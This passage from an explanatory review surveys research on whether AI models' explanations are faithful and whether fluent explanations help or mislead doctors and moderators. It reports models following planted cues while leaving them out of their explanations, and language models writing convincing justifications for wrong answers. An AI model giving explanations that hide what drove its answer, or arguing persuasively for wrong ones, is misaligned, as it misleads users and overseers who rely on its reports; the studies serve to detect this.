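When the text hint was added, the model's explanations mentioned a cue much more often, but its answers became slightly worse. Counting any mention of a cue doesn't show which cue the model mentioned. Of the 49 wrong answers with both cues, 35 had explanations that mentioned only the text hint, 3 only the marks, 5 both and 6 neither. The marks were therefore missing from 41 explanations, though some of those answers may have followed the text hint alone.

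Asking the model to disclose cues didn't improve its answers. On 40 of the colour questions, the researchers told it to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. The number of wrong answers that didn't mention a cue fell from 6 to 0, but the model still gave the wrong answer the cue suggested 39 times.

The behaviour of newer closed models varied by task. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them, but it resisted them on all 48 questions about recoloured photos. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 questions about shapes and mentioned them every time. These samples are too small to rank the models. The judge's labels for whether an explanation mentioned a cue seem sound, since they matched the final human labels in 112 of 113 cases.

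Tests can also place the cue in the model's own reasoning. In a text-only experiment, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a thought that the model should leave out an obvious name, such as Einstein's, then checks whether the model discloses why the name is missing.

Critics can fairly object that every explanation leaves something out, so omitting a cue doesn't make the stated reasons false. A hint may lead a model to use a different part of the picture, which the explanation may then describe accurately. An explanation can also mention a cue without admitting its influence, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues include explanations that mention a cue and reject it in their count. And a planted cue shows only whether the explanation discloses that cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues still prefer this kind of test because it requires the fewest assumptions. The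 tester knows what changed the answer and only has to look for it in the explanation.

### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help a reader predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this property simulatability. They measure it by having a person or another model predict answers to changed inputs, first without the explanation and then with it:

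gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

For the flooded-street post, the reader would have to predict each model's label when the photo shows a sunny road instead. The explanation that A and D share suggests "not sarcastic", which is right for A but wrong for D. Most readers would predict "not sarcastic" even without the explanation, because the caption now fits the photo, so the gain would be 0 for both models even though only D's explanation is unfaithful. The test works better on inputs where the model's behaviour is hard to guess.

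*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several types of explanation using 1,204 pairs of questions about text passages, without images. Given a model's answer to one question, GPT-5-mini predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
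|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| A fluent rewrite of the most influential evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

An attribution method identified influential sentences and words by changing parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. Copying the top-ranked sentence into a fixed template helped far more than having GPT-4o mini write up the evidence fluently. Explanations written after the answer, which read like ordinary justifications, also added little.

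The large gains for reasoning before the answer are harder to interpret, because that reasoning may contain facts from the passage that help with the second question. In one successful case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. Any competent reader could have used that fact to predict, as GPT-5-mini correctly did, that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded.

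Hong and Roth tested this possibility by using one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for those of the other two models. Most of the gain therefore came from information that applied to all three models, and only the remaining 6 or so points might be specific to how Llama decides. The same comparison would make the gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, described earlier, easier to interpret.

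Balasubramanian and colleagues object that simulatability assumes a model is logically consistent from one input to the next. A model could rely on the water in one photo and ignore it in a similar one. An explanation that cited the water would be faithful for the first photo but would lead readers to the wrong prediction for the second.

### Training an explainer to follow the classifier

The tests described so far examine explanations after a model has written them. With CAuSE, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues try to make explanations faithful through training. The classifier that CAuSE explains has an encoder that turns a meme into a list of numbers and final layers that turn those numbers into a label. A small network passes the same numbers to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which writes the explanation.

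Besides training GPT-2 on reference explanations, the researchers add a copy of the classifier's final layers, which receives a condensed version of GPT-2's output. Three further training objectives apply to this copy:

- It must predict the same label as the classifier.
- Its internal weights must stay close to the classifier's.
- It must respond to interference in the same way.

The last objective uses interchange intervention. The researchers run one meme through the final layers and record the activity of a random 20% of the neurons. They then run a second meme but overwrite those neurons with the recorded values, which can change the predicted label. They do the same in the copy and train it to reduce the difference between the two altered outputs. A copy that reached the same labels through a different process would probably respond differently to the intervention.

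The researchers alter the classifier's internal representation of a meme until the classifier changes its label, then check whether the explainer switches to the new label. They combine the score from this test with the share of outputs that name a possible label. The table shows the combined score, out of 100, for four classifiers on the Hateful Memes dataset.

| Classifier | Reference explanations only | Plus matching labels | Full CAuSE |
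|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 18.2 | 10.5 | 52.7 |
| VisualBERT | 38.9 | 40.7 | 51.5 |
| FLAVA | 4.5 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 55.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 |

Full CAuSE did best for three of the four classifiers, though its lead for Qwen-VL was very small. But the score covers only the label, not the reason. If the explainer switches from "not offensive" to "offensive because it mocks Muslims" when the classifier does, it gets full credit even if the classifier reacted to something else. The paper's mathematical proof has the same limitation, since it concerns how the explainer and the copied layers respond to interference, not whether the stated reason is true of the classifier.

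Asked whether a storm was going on in a photo, a classifier answered "yes", and CAuSE explained "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a shortcut, in which the classifier associates black-and-white photos with storms. Finding such a shortcut would be valuable, but the explanation could also be a poor sentence from a small language model. Showing the classifier a colour version of the photo would help to determine which is true.

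In the team's one comparison involving reasons, a multimodal model ranked the explanations by how well they matched the output of LIME, a method that estimates which words and image regions influenced a classifier. On a scale where 1 is average, CAuSE scored 1.08 on hateful memes, compared with 0.98 for training on reference explanations alone. The advantage is small, and the result depends on how reliable LIME's estimates are.

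### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests based on editing the input measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another without examining how the model produced them. A model can be consistent for the wrong reason, as A's would be if it had reacted to the grey sky. EDCT reduces this risk by editing only the water, but its check still allows almost 30% of the pixels elsewhere to change. CC-SHAP uses contributions as well as outputs, but Parcalabescu and Frank also describe it as a measure of self-consistency that examines little of the model's inner workings.

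They also found that older editing tests can fail completely. On open questions about photos, five of six tests gave three models scores of either 100% or close to 0. Some of these tests, such as cutting off the model's reasoning, count a changed answer as faithful, while others, such as paraphrasing the reasoning, count it as unfaithful. If almost any edit changes the wording of an answer, the first kind will produce scores near 100% and the second near 0, regardless of how the model reached its answer. On a multiple-choice task, the same five tests gave scores between 22% and 77%. Classification should cause fewer problems of this kind, because a program can easily tell whether a label has changed.

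Ding and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They don't claim that EDCT reveals a model's internal reasoning, and they take a pass to mean only that these particular edits exposed no inconsistency. A failure is more informative, provided that the model read the edited image correctly, so the test is better at rejecting explanations than at confirming them.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a single run can't be definitive evidence of faithfulness. D's model could pass by luck if it answers "not sarcastic" for the sunny road. Ding and colleagues ran their whole benchmark five times with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got an average score of 0.578, with a standard deviation of 0.036. The average is fairly stable, although individual results may vary. But the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.6V in the benchmark table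 is only about 0.03, which is too small to rank them with confidence.

A single run is also stronger evidence when the effect is larger. Suppose A's model changes its label in 90% of runs after the edit, and D's does so in 10%, purely by chance. A changed label is then nine times as likely with A's model as with D's, so seeing one is useful evidence. If the figures are 30% and 10%, it is only three times as likely, and the tester should repeat the test many times.

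Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even removing a comma can change an answer, so a control edit would also help. The tester could repaint a parked car in the flooded street and count how often the label changes. If it changes as often as when the tester removes the water, the change in A's label is not evidence that the water mattered.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also consider these tests unsuitable because a model may ignore its input and answer from general knowledge. For instance, models sometimes still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed. But Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. If an explanation names certain words as the basis for an answer, and the model gives the same answer without them, the explanation is doubtful unless the remaining text supports that answer.

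A model's result on one test is also a poor guide to its result on another. Across the six models in EDCT-Bench, Ding and colleagues found no uniform relationship between EDCT scores and results on the cue tests from Balasubramanian and colleagues. With only six models, a real relationship would be hard to detect. But a model could easily do well on one test and badly on the other, because EDCT checks the reasons that an explanation gives, while the cue tests use planted cues to check for a reason that it leaves out.

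## Whether fluent explanations help readers or hide errors

Tests of faithfulness examine the model, but a moderator or a doctor usually needs to decide whether to accept the model's label for the case in front of them. Researchers study this by asking people to make such decisions, showing only some participants an explanation, and comparing how often each group decides correctly.

### Usefulness, preference and trust

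An explanation's usefulness is the change it makes to what readers get right:

usefulness = accuracy with label and explanation − accuracy with label alone

Readers with and without an explanation both need to see the label, because a good label improves decisions by itself. If only the readers with an explanation saw the label, the measured benefit of the explanation would include the benefit of the label.

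Suppose a model labels 100 posts as sarcastic or sincere and gets 80 right. The table gives invented results for moderators who review these labels with and without explanations.

| | Label alone | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 80 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The explanations improve accuracy by two percentage points, yet the moderators catch only half as many of the model's mistakes. They have become more willing to agree with any label, which pays off because most labels are right. With a worse model it would not. If q is the share of labels that are right, then

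usefulness = q × (change on right labels) + (1 − q) × (change on wrong labels)

Here the explanations raise accuracy by 10 points on right labels and lower it by 30 points on wrong ones. If 80% of the labels are right (q = 0.8), the net change is 8 − 6 = 2 points. If only half are right (q = 0.5), it is 5 − 15 = −10 points. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how the same explanations would work with a model that makes more mistakes.

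Readers can like an explanation more and trust the model more without making better decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the explanations pointed to skin features that dermatologists look for. Clinicians trusted the system and their own diagnoses more than they did with unexplained advice, but their diagnoses were no more accurate. High scores from an LLM judge don't guarantee that an explanation helps people either. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, built a system that explains logic programs in words. LLM judges rated its explanations more highly, but people who learned from them gained no advantage.

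### Chest X-rays with imperfect advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) measured how useful explanations were to 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. The researchers wanted participants who knew enough to disagree with an AI but could still benefit from its help.

Each participant assessed 80 X-rays. Every case came with some information about the patient and one finding that the AI suggested, such as pneumonia. The participant answered that the finding was "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". There were four conditions, with 20 cases in each:

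- The AI's advice alone.
- The advice with a saliency map, which is a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the classifier.
- The advice with a written explanation.
- The advice with both.

Participants believed they were working with four different AI models, but the same classifier produced all the advice. The researchers chose cases so that 70% of the advice was right. The written explanations came from a small model trained on MIMIC-NLE, the collection of radiology-report sentences described earlier, so they resembled a radiologist's notes more than a chatbot's answers.

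Three radiologists checked the advice and rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. The rating covers the facts in the explanation, not the diagnosis. An explanation could, for example, correctly describe an opacity and its location but attribute it to the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gave four kinds of case:

| | Lower-rated explanation | Higher-rated explanation |
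|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing: the AI suggests a collapsed area of lung, and the poor explanation helps the doctor notice the mistake | Misleading: the AI suggests bleeding in the lung, and the good explanation leads the doctor to agree |
| **Right advice** | Confusing: the AI correctly suggests that the patient has inhaled food or liquid, but the poor explanation makes the doctor doubt it | Convincing: the AI correctly suggests pneumonia, and the good explanation leads the doctor to agree |

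Kayser and colleagues say an earlier experiment on bird classification was the first to test written explanations on people in this way. That experiment treated explanations as either correct or incorrect and did not define correctness for wrong advice, so it couldn't separate revealing cases from misleading ones.

After the 80 cases, participants ranked the four conditions. Text alone had the best average rank (1.85), followed by text and saliency map together (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and the map alone (3.11). Text also scored highest on all five qualities in the survey. Participants estimated that the "model" with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

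These preferences did not translate into better decisions. Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared only when the researchers looked at particular kinds of case:

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Text against map | −6.2 points |
| Wrong advice | Text against both together | −7.3 points |
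| Confusing | Text against map | +6.6 points |
| Confusing | Text against both together | +5.7 points |
| Revealing or convincing | Both together against no explanation | +6.3 points |
| Revealing or convincing | Both together against text | +7.1 points |
| Revealing or convincing | Both together against map | +4.5 points |

The clearest evidence that text is worse than no explanation comes from the misleading cases, where participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than without an explanation. The first two rows don't show this, because they compare text with other explanations.

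Text seems to have made participants more likely to agree with the advice in general. They agreed with 67.3% of the advice that came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation. Agreeing more often lowers accuracy when the advice is wrong and raises it in confusing cases, where the advice is right but the explanation might lead the reader to reject it. These effects can cancel out, which would explain how text led to more over-reliance without lowering accuracy overall.

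Participants thought the model with the saliency map was inaccurate, so the map may have helped by making them readier to reject the model's advice, including when it was wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants liked the combination of text and map almost as much as text alone and still caught more mistakes with it.

The last three rows, in which the combination looks best, cover only cases where the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. A doctor using a real system doesn't know which cases these are. In the misleading and confusing cases, accuracy fell by 3.9 points with the combination (p = 0.06) and by 4.9 points with the map alone. The combination is therefore a good choice for a model whose explanations get noticeably worse when its advice is wrong. If the explanations stay good, the extra information can make the mistake harder to see.

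Making every explanation more factually correct without improving the labels would help by turning confusing cases into convincing ones, but it would also turn revealing cases into misleading ones.

The experiment took place online, and participants had no chance to learn the system's weaknesses over weeks of use. The classifier was also much less accurate than a hospital would want. Text explanations slowed participants down, from an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray with advice alone to 42.8 seconds.

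### The claim that fluency hides errors

Results like these support the broader claim that fluent explanations make wrong labels look right, so readers miss mistakes they would otherwise catch. This concern predates today's language models. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Those explanations included highlighted words, so over-reliance may not require fluent prose.

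In the largest test with images, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*) asked 623 people without medical training whether photos showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photos with and without AI advice, which was right for 10 photos and wrong for 2. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V. The table shows how much the advice changed accuracy, in percentage points.

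| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations led to the biggest gain when the AI was right and the biggest loss when it was wrong. The extra loss compared with the basic version was statistically significant (p = 0.035). The other two additions had smaller effects in the same directions. All three additions supported the AI's prediction and made people follow it more.

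Text also had the highest overall score, although the differences between the four versions were not statistically significant. Under the formula for usefulness, this score depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the basic version, text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, text would be the better choice whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. In the experiment, the AI was right 83% of the time.

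That calculation treats all mistakes as equal. Someone who wrongly suspects a harmless mole makes an unnecessary appointment, but someone who dismisses a melanoma may delay treatment. A small gain in average accuracy may not be worth more missed cancers.

GPT-4V rarely invented features that weren't in the photo. In one case, it mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma and wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Unusual moles are often uneven, so checking each statement might reveal few errors. The explanation misled people because it treated an ambiguous feature as a sign of cancer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone.

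*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 73% of the time, so the loss on wrong advice would have to exceed 17 points to outweigh the gain.

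In these studies, the model explained its own prediction or another system's. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) instead gave language models wrong answers and asked for explanations, which made the answers look right to people and to LLM judges. The models often reframed the question or presented only the details that favoured the answer. People rated how convincing the explanations were but did not use them to make decisions, and the raters agreed poorly with each other. The LLM judges' ratings did not correlate significantly with people's, so a judge's scores would not reliably show which explanations are most likely to mislead a person.

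### Is fluency the cause?

These results don't isolate fluency, because a written explanation also differs from a heat map in length, content and format. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* by varying the style of the text. GPT-4o used short tables of facts, without images, to predict whether a student would pass a class in one task and whether someone earned more than a certain amount in the other. It explained its predictions in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style, and the explanations had roughly the same length and reading level across styles.

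The 320 participants each made 20 decisions, seeing either a prediction alone or a prediction with one style of explanation. They followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. More persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to decline slightly with the most extreme style, whose exaggerated language may have made readers suspicious. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.44). The researchers had expected reliance to rise and accuracy to fall as the text became more persuasive.

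The extra reliance didn't help because much of it was on wrong predictions. When people saw only the predictions, they followed correct ones noticeably more often than wrong ones, but this difference was smaller when they also saw an explanation. About 30% of people did better than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% for the two persuasive styles, though this difference could be due to chance.

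The study suggests that whether the model gives a reason matters more than how forcefully it does so. It doesn't rule out an effect of fluency, because even the neutral explanations were well written. A direct test would compare a polished explanation with a clumsy one that contains the same facts. Marusich and colleagues also told participants after each decision whether they had been right, so they could learn how much to trust the AI. Moderators and doctors rarely get such prompt feedback.

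### Experiments in which written explanations helped

The general claim predicts that readers will catch fewer errors when they have more reasoning to read. An experiment with 101 radiologists in the United States found no such effect for one format. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists wrote their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. A control group had no AI advice, and the other groups received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

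- A diagnosis with a brief comment, about 63 words on average.
- Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short reason.
- One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, about 189 words on average.

Accuracy was highest with step-by-step reasoning. It was 12.2 points higher than with no advice, 7.2 points higher than with the brief output and 9.7 points higher than with the list.

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step output in 30.4% of cases and the brief output in 30.6%. The step-by-step explanation was three times as long but made them no more likely to accept a mistake. They followed the list of five options far more often, in 80.0% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options seem complete, so doctors stop considering others.

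The accuracy gain is less certain than it looks, because GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave the brief output (75%). That difference could account for most of the 7.2 points. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, readers' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the brief output, and the effect was no longer significant. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.016). The restricted comparison also drops the cases in which the format made the most difference, so the evidence for a benefit is mixed. The evidence that longer reasoning did not increase over-reliance is clearer.

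A second exception comes from a study whose title suggests the opposite. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argued that fluent explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the visual task, people chose the missing panel in a grid of abstract shapes. In the verbal task, they answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In the two main experiments, the AI was right for six out of ten questions, and each group had 20 people. "Error recovery" was the share of the AI's mistakes for which the person chose the right answer.

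| | Accuracy: shapes | Error recovery: shapes | Accuracy: LSAT | Error recovery: LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with LLM explanation | 57.0% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Prediction with probabilities | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction alone | 53.5% | Not stated | 48.5% | 27.5% |

On the LSAT questions, people with LLM explanations were far more accurate than those with the prediction alone, and they corrected more of the AI's mistakes. They were the only group to do better than the AI itself. Explanations written by LSAT experts helped much less, and people who read them were 55.5% accurate.

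The results for the shapes give only uncertain support to the claim that explanations hide errors. The first version of the paper reported a highly significant difference in error recovery between the groups, but the test statistic was identical to the one for accuracy (50.55). The two statistics were also identical in the LSAT experiment (22.30). Two different measures are very unlikely to produce exactly the same value, so at least one figure in each pair is probably a mistake. In a revised version, now titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the difference in error recovery for the shapes is not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

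A p-value just above 0.05 doesn't show that explanations had no effect. The gap between 16.2% and 37.5% is large, but it comes from 13 of 80 mistakes corrected in one group and 30 of 80 in the other, with only 20 people in each group. Cohen and colleagues also didn't calculate in advance how many participants they would need to detect a difference. The result justifies a larger experiment but doesn't support a general conclusion about fluency.

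In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's prediction, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then 48.8%, while their confidence rose only at the last step, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. This fits the idea that explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy. But the averages combine written explanations with heat maps, so they don't show the effect of written explanations alone.

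### Whether readers can check the explanation

Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference between their tasks to format. Written explanations suit a verbal problem, but a reader has to translate a written description of shapes back into a picture. Another possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a reader who doubts a step can go back to the passage.

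Readers can check many image-and-text explanations in a similar way. For example, they can rule out output B's traffic jam by looking at the flooded street, though the photo in the "goyim" meme wouldn't help on its own.

Readers need to know how to interpret an image as well as see it. The people in the skin study could see every mole, but they didn't know how uneven a border has to be before it is suspicious. The explanation told them what to look for, and they probably found it once they looked. In the student and income predictions, the facts in the table weren't enough to determine the answer, which may be one reason explanations didn't improve accuracy there.

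Readers who can see that an answer is wrong may still form a false idea of the model. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested this by removing the colour from photos and computer-generated scenes before showing them to models that answer questions and explain their answers. The 160 participants saw the images in full colour and didn't know about the change. Half saw only the model's answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. For the grey images, the researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly in colour but wrongly in grey.

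People who read the explanations rated the models higher on every ability, including recognising colours, even though the explanations should have made the problem easier to spot. Average ratings for colour recognition were between 1.69 and 1.84 out of 5 without explanations and between 1.93 and 2.36 with them. Ratings for overall competence rose from 1.60–1.91 to 1.88–2.21.

Some of the increase may be fair, because explanations that correctly mention shapes or materials are evidence of abilities that the grey images didn't affect. The higher ratings for colour have no such justification. One model, asked about the season in a photo, wrongly answered "fall" "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had no colour information and had presumably guessed that trees are green. The trees were green in the version participants saw, so participants who compared the explanation with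 the photo would have thought the model could recognise colours.

The explanations did not hide the wrong answers, however. Ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale in both groups, far below those for colour images. Sieker and colleagues asked people to judge the model, not to decide whether to follow it, so the study shows a false impression of competence, not over-reliance. BERTScore, used to measure closeness to the reference explanations, did not help find the problem, because the models' scores differed by at most 0.02 between colour and grey images.

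### Expertise

Training should protect readers, because it gives them something to compare the explanation with. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues had 153 primary care doctors diagnose skin conditions from photos. Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation they saw. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, says the harmful effect fades sharply, though not completely, with clinical training.

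The figures are weaker evidence than they seem that doctors resist wrong advice. The doctors had to name the disease themselves, and without the AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice can't lower such a score by much, however readily doctors accept it. The lay participants started at 69.7% on a much easier task, so their score could fall further. A better measure would be how often doctors changed their answer to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

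The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in difficulty. They classed people as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. More of the students than the doctors were deferential. But a doctor who ignored the AI's wrong advice and made a different mistake would also count as deferential, so the measure does not separate reliance on the AI from a lack of knowledge.

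When the AI was right, written explanations improved the doctors' accuracy by 17.7 points, the smallest gain of the four versions. The gain was about 8 points larger when doctors saw the prediction with only a confidence figure, though this difference could be due to chance. Written explanations did help doctors judge their own answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without any AI advice.

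The radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, rejected most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when these came with step-by-step reasoning but accepted most of them when they were at the top of a list. Participants in the chest X-ray study also had relevant training, yet good explanations of wrong advice misled them. Expertise therefore seems to reduce the risk of being misled by some forms of advice, but not to remove it.

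### What appears beside the text

In the chest X-ray study, adding a saliency map to the text made people more likely to catch wrong advice. A map can show that the classifier was responding to the wrong part of the lung even when the text sounds reasonable.

In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (2026), Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues had people identify dog breeds with the help of an AI. Some predictions came with only a heat map, while others also had a narrative explanation from GPT-4o. The narratives made people more confident, especially when the AI was right, but did not improve overall accuracy. They also made people more likely to accept wrong predictions.

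Naiseh and colleagues added text to a map but did not test text alone, so the map may still have prevented some mistakes. In the chest X-ray study, when the advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with the map alone and 7.3 points lower than with both, so adding text to the map made almost no difference. The two studies' results therefore differ on whether adding text to a map does harm. The chest X-ray text came from a model that used the classifier's own image features and had learned from radiologists' sentences, which may have made its weak explanations easier for doctors to recognise.

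The timing of the AI's advice can also matter. Xu and colleagues showed the advice to some people before they made a decision and to others afterwards. Among the doctors who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. But once both groups had considered each photo twice, their overall accuracy was about the same.

Probabilities could also supplement or replace text explanations. In the experiment with shapes, people who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected more of its mistakes than people who saw text, though the statistical doubts above apply here too. Cohen and colleagues also tested a rule that would use the AI's answer when its first choice was much more probable than its second, and the person's answer otherwise. They calculated that this rule would have been 69.5% accurate, higher than any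 group of participants or the AI alone.

Showing readers the model's probability helps only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. On the LSAT questions, the model was usually almost certain whether or not it was right, and people who saw its probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answer. Some of the meme classifiers described earlier had the same problem. With models like these, a probability can make a wrong label look as well supported as a fluent explanation can.
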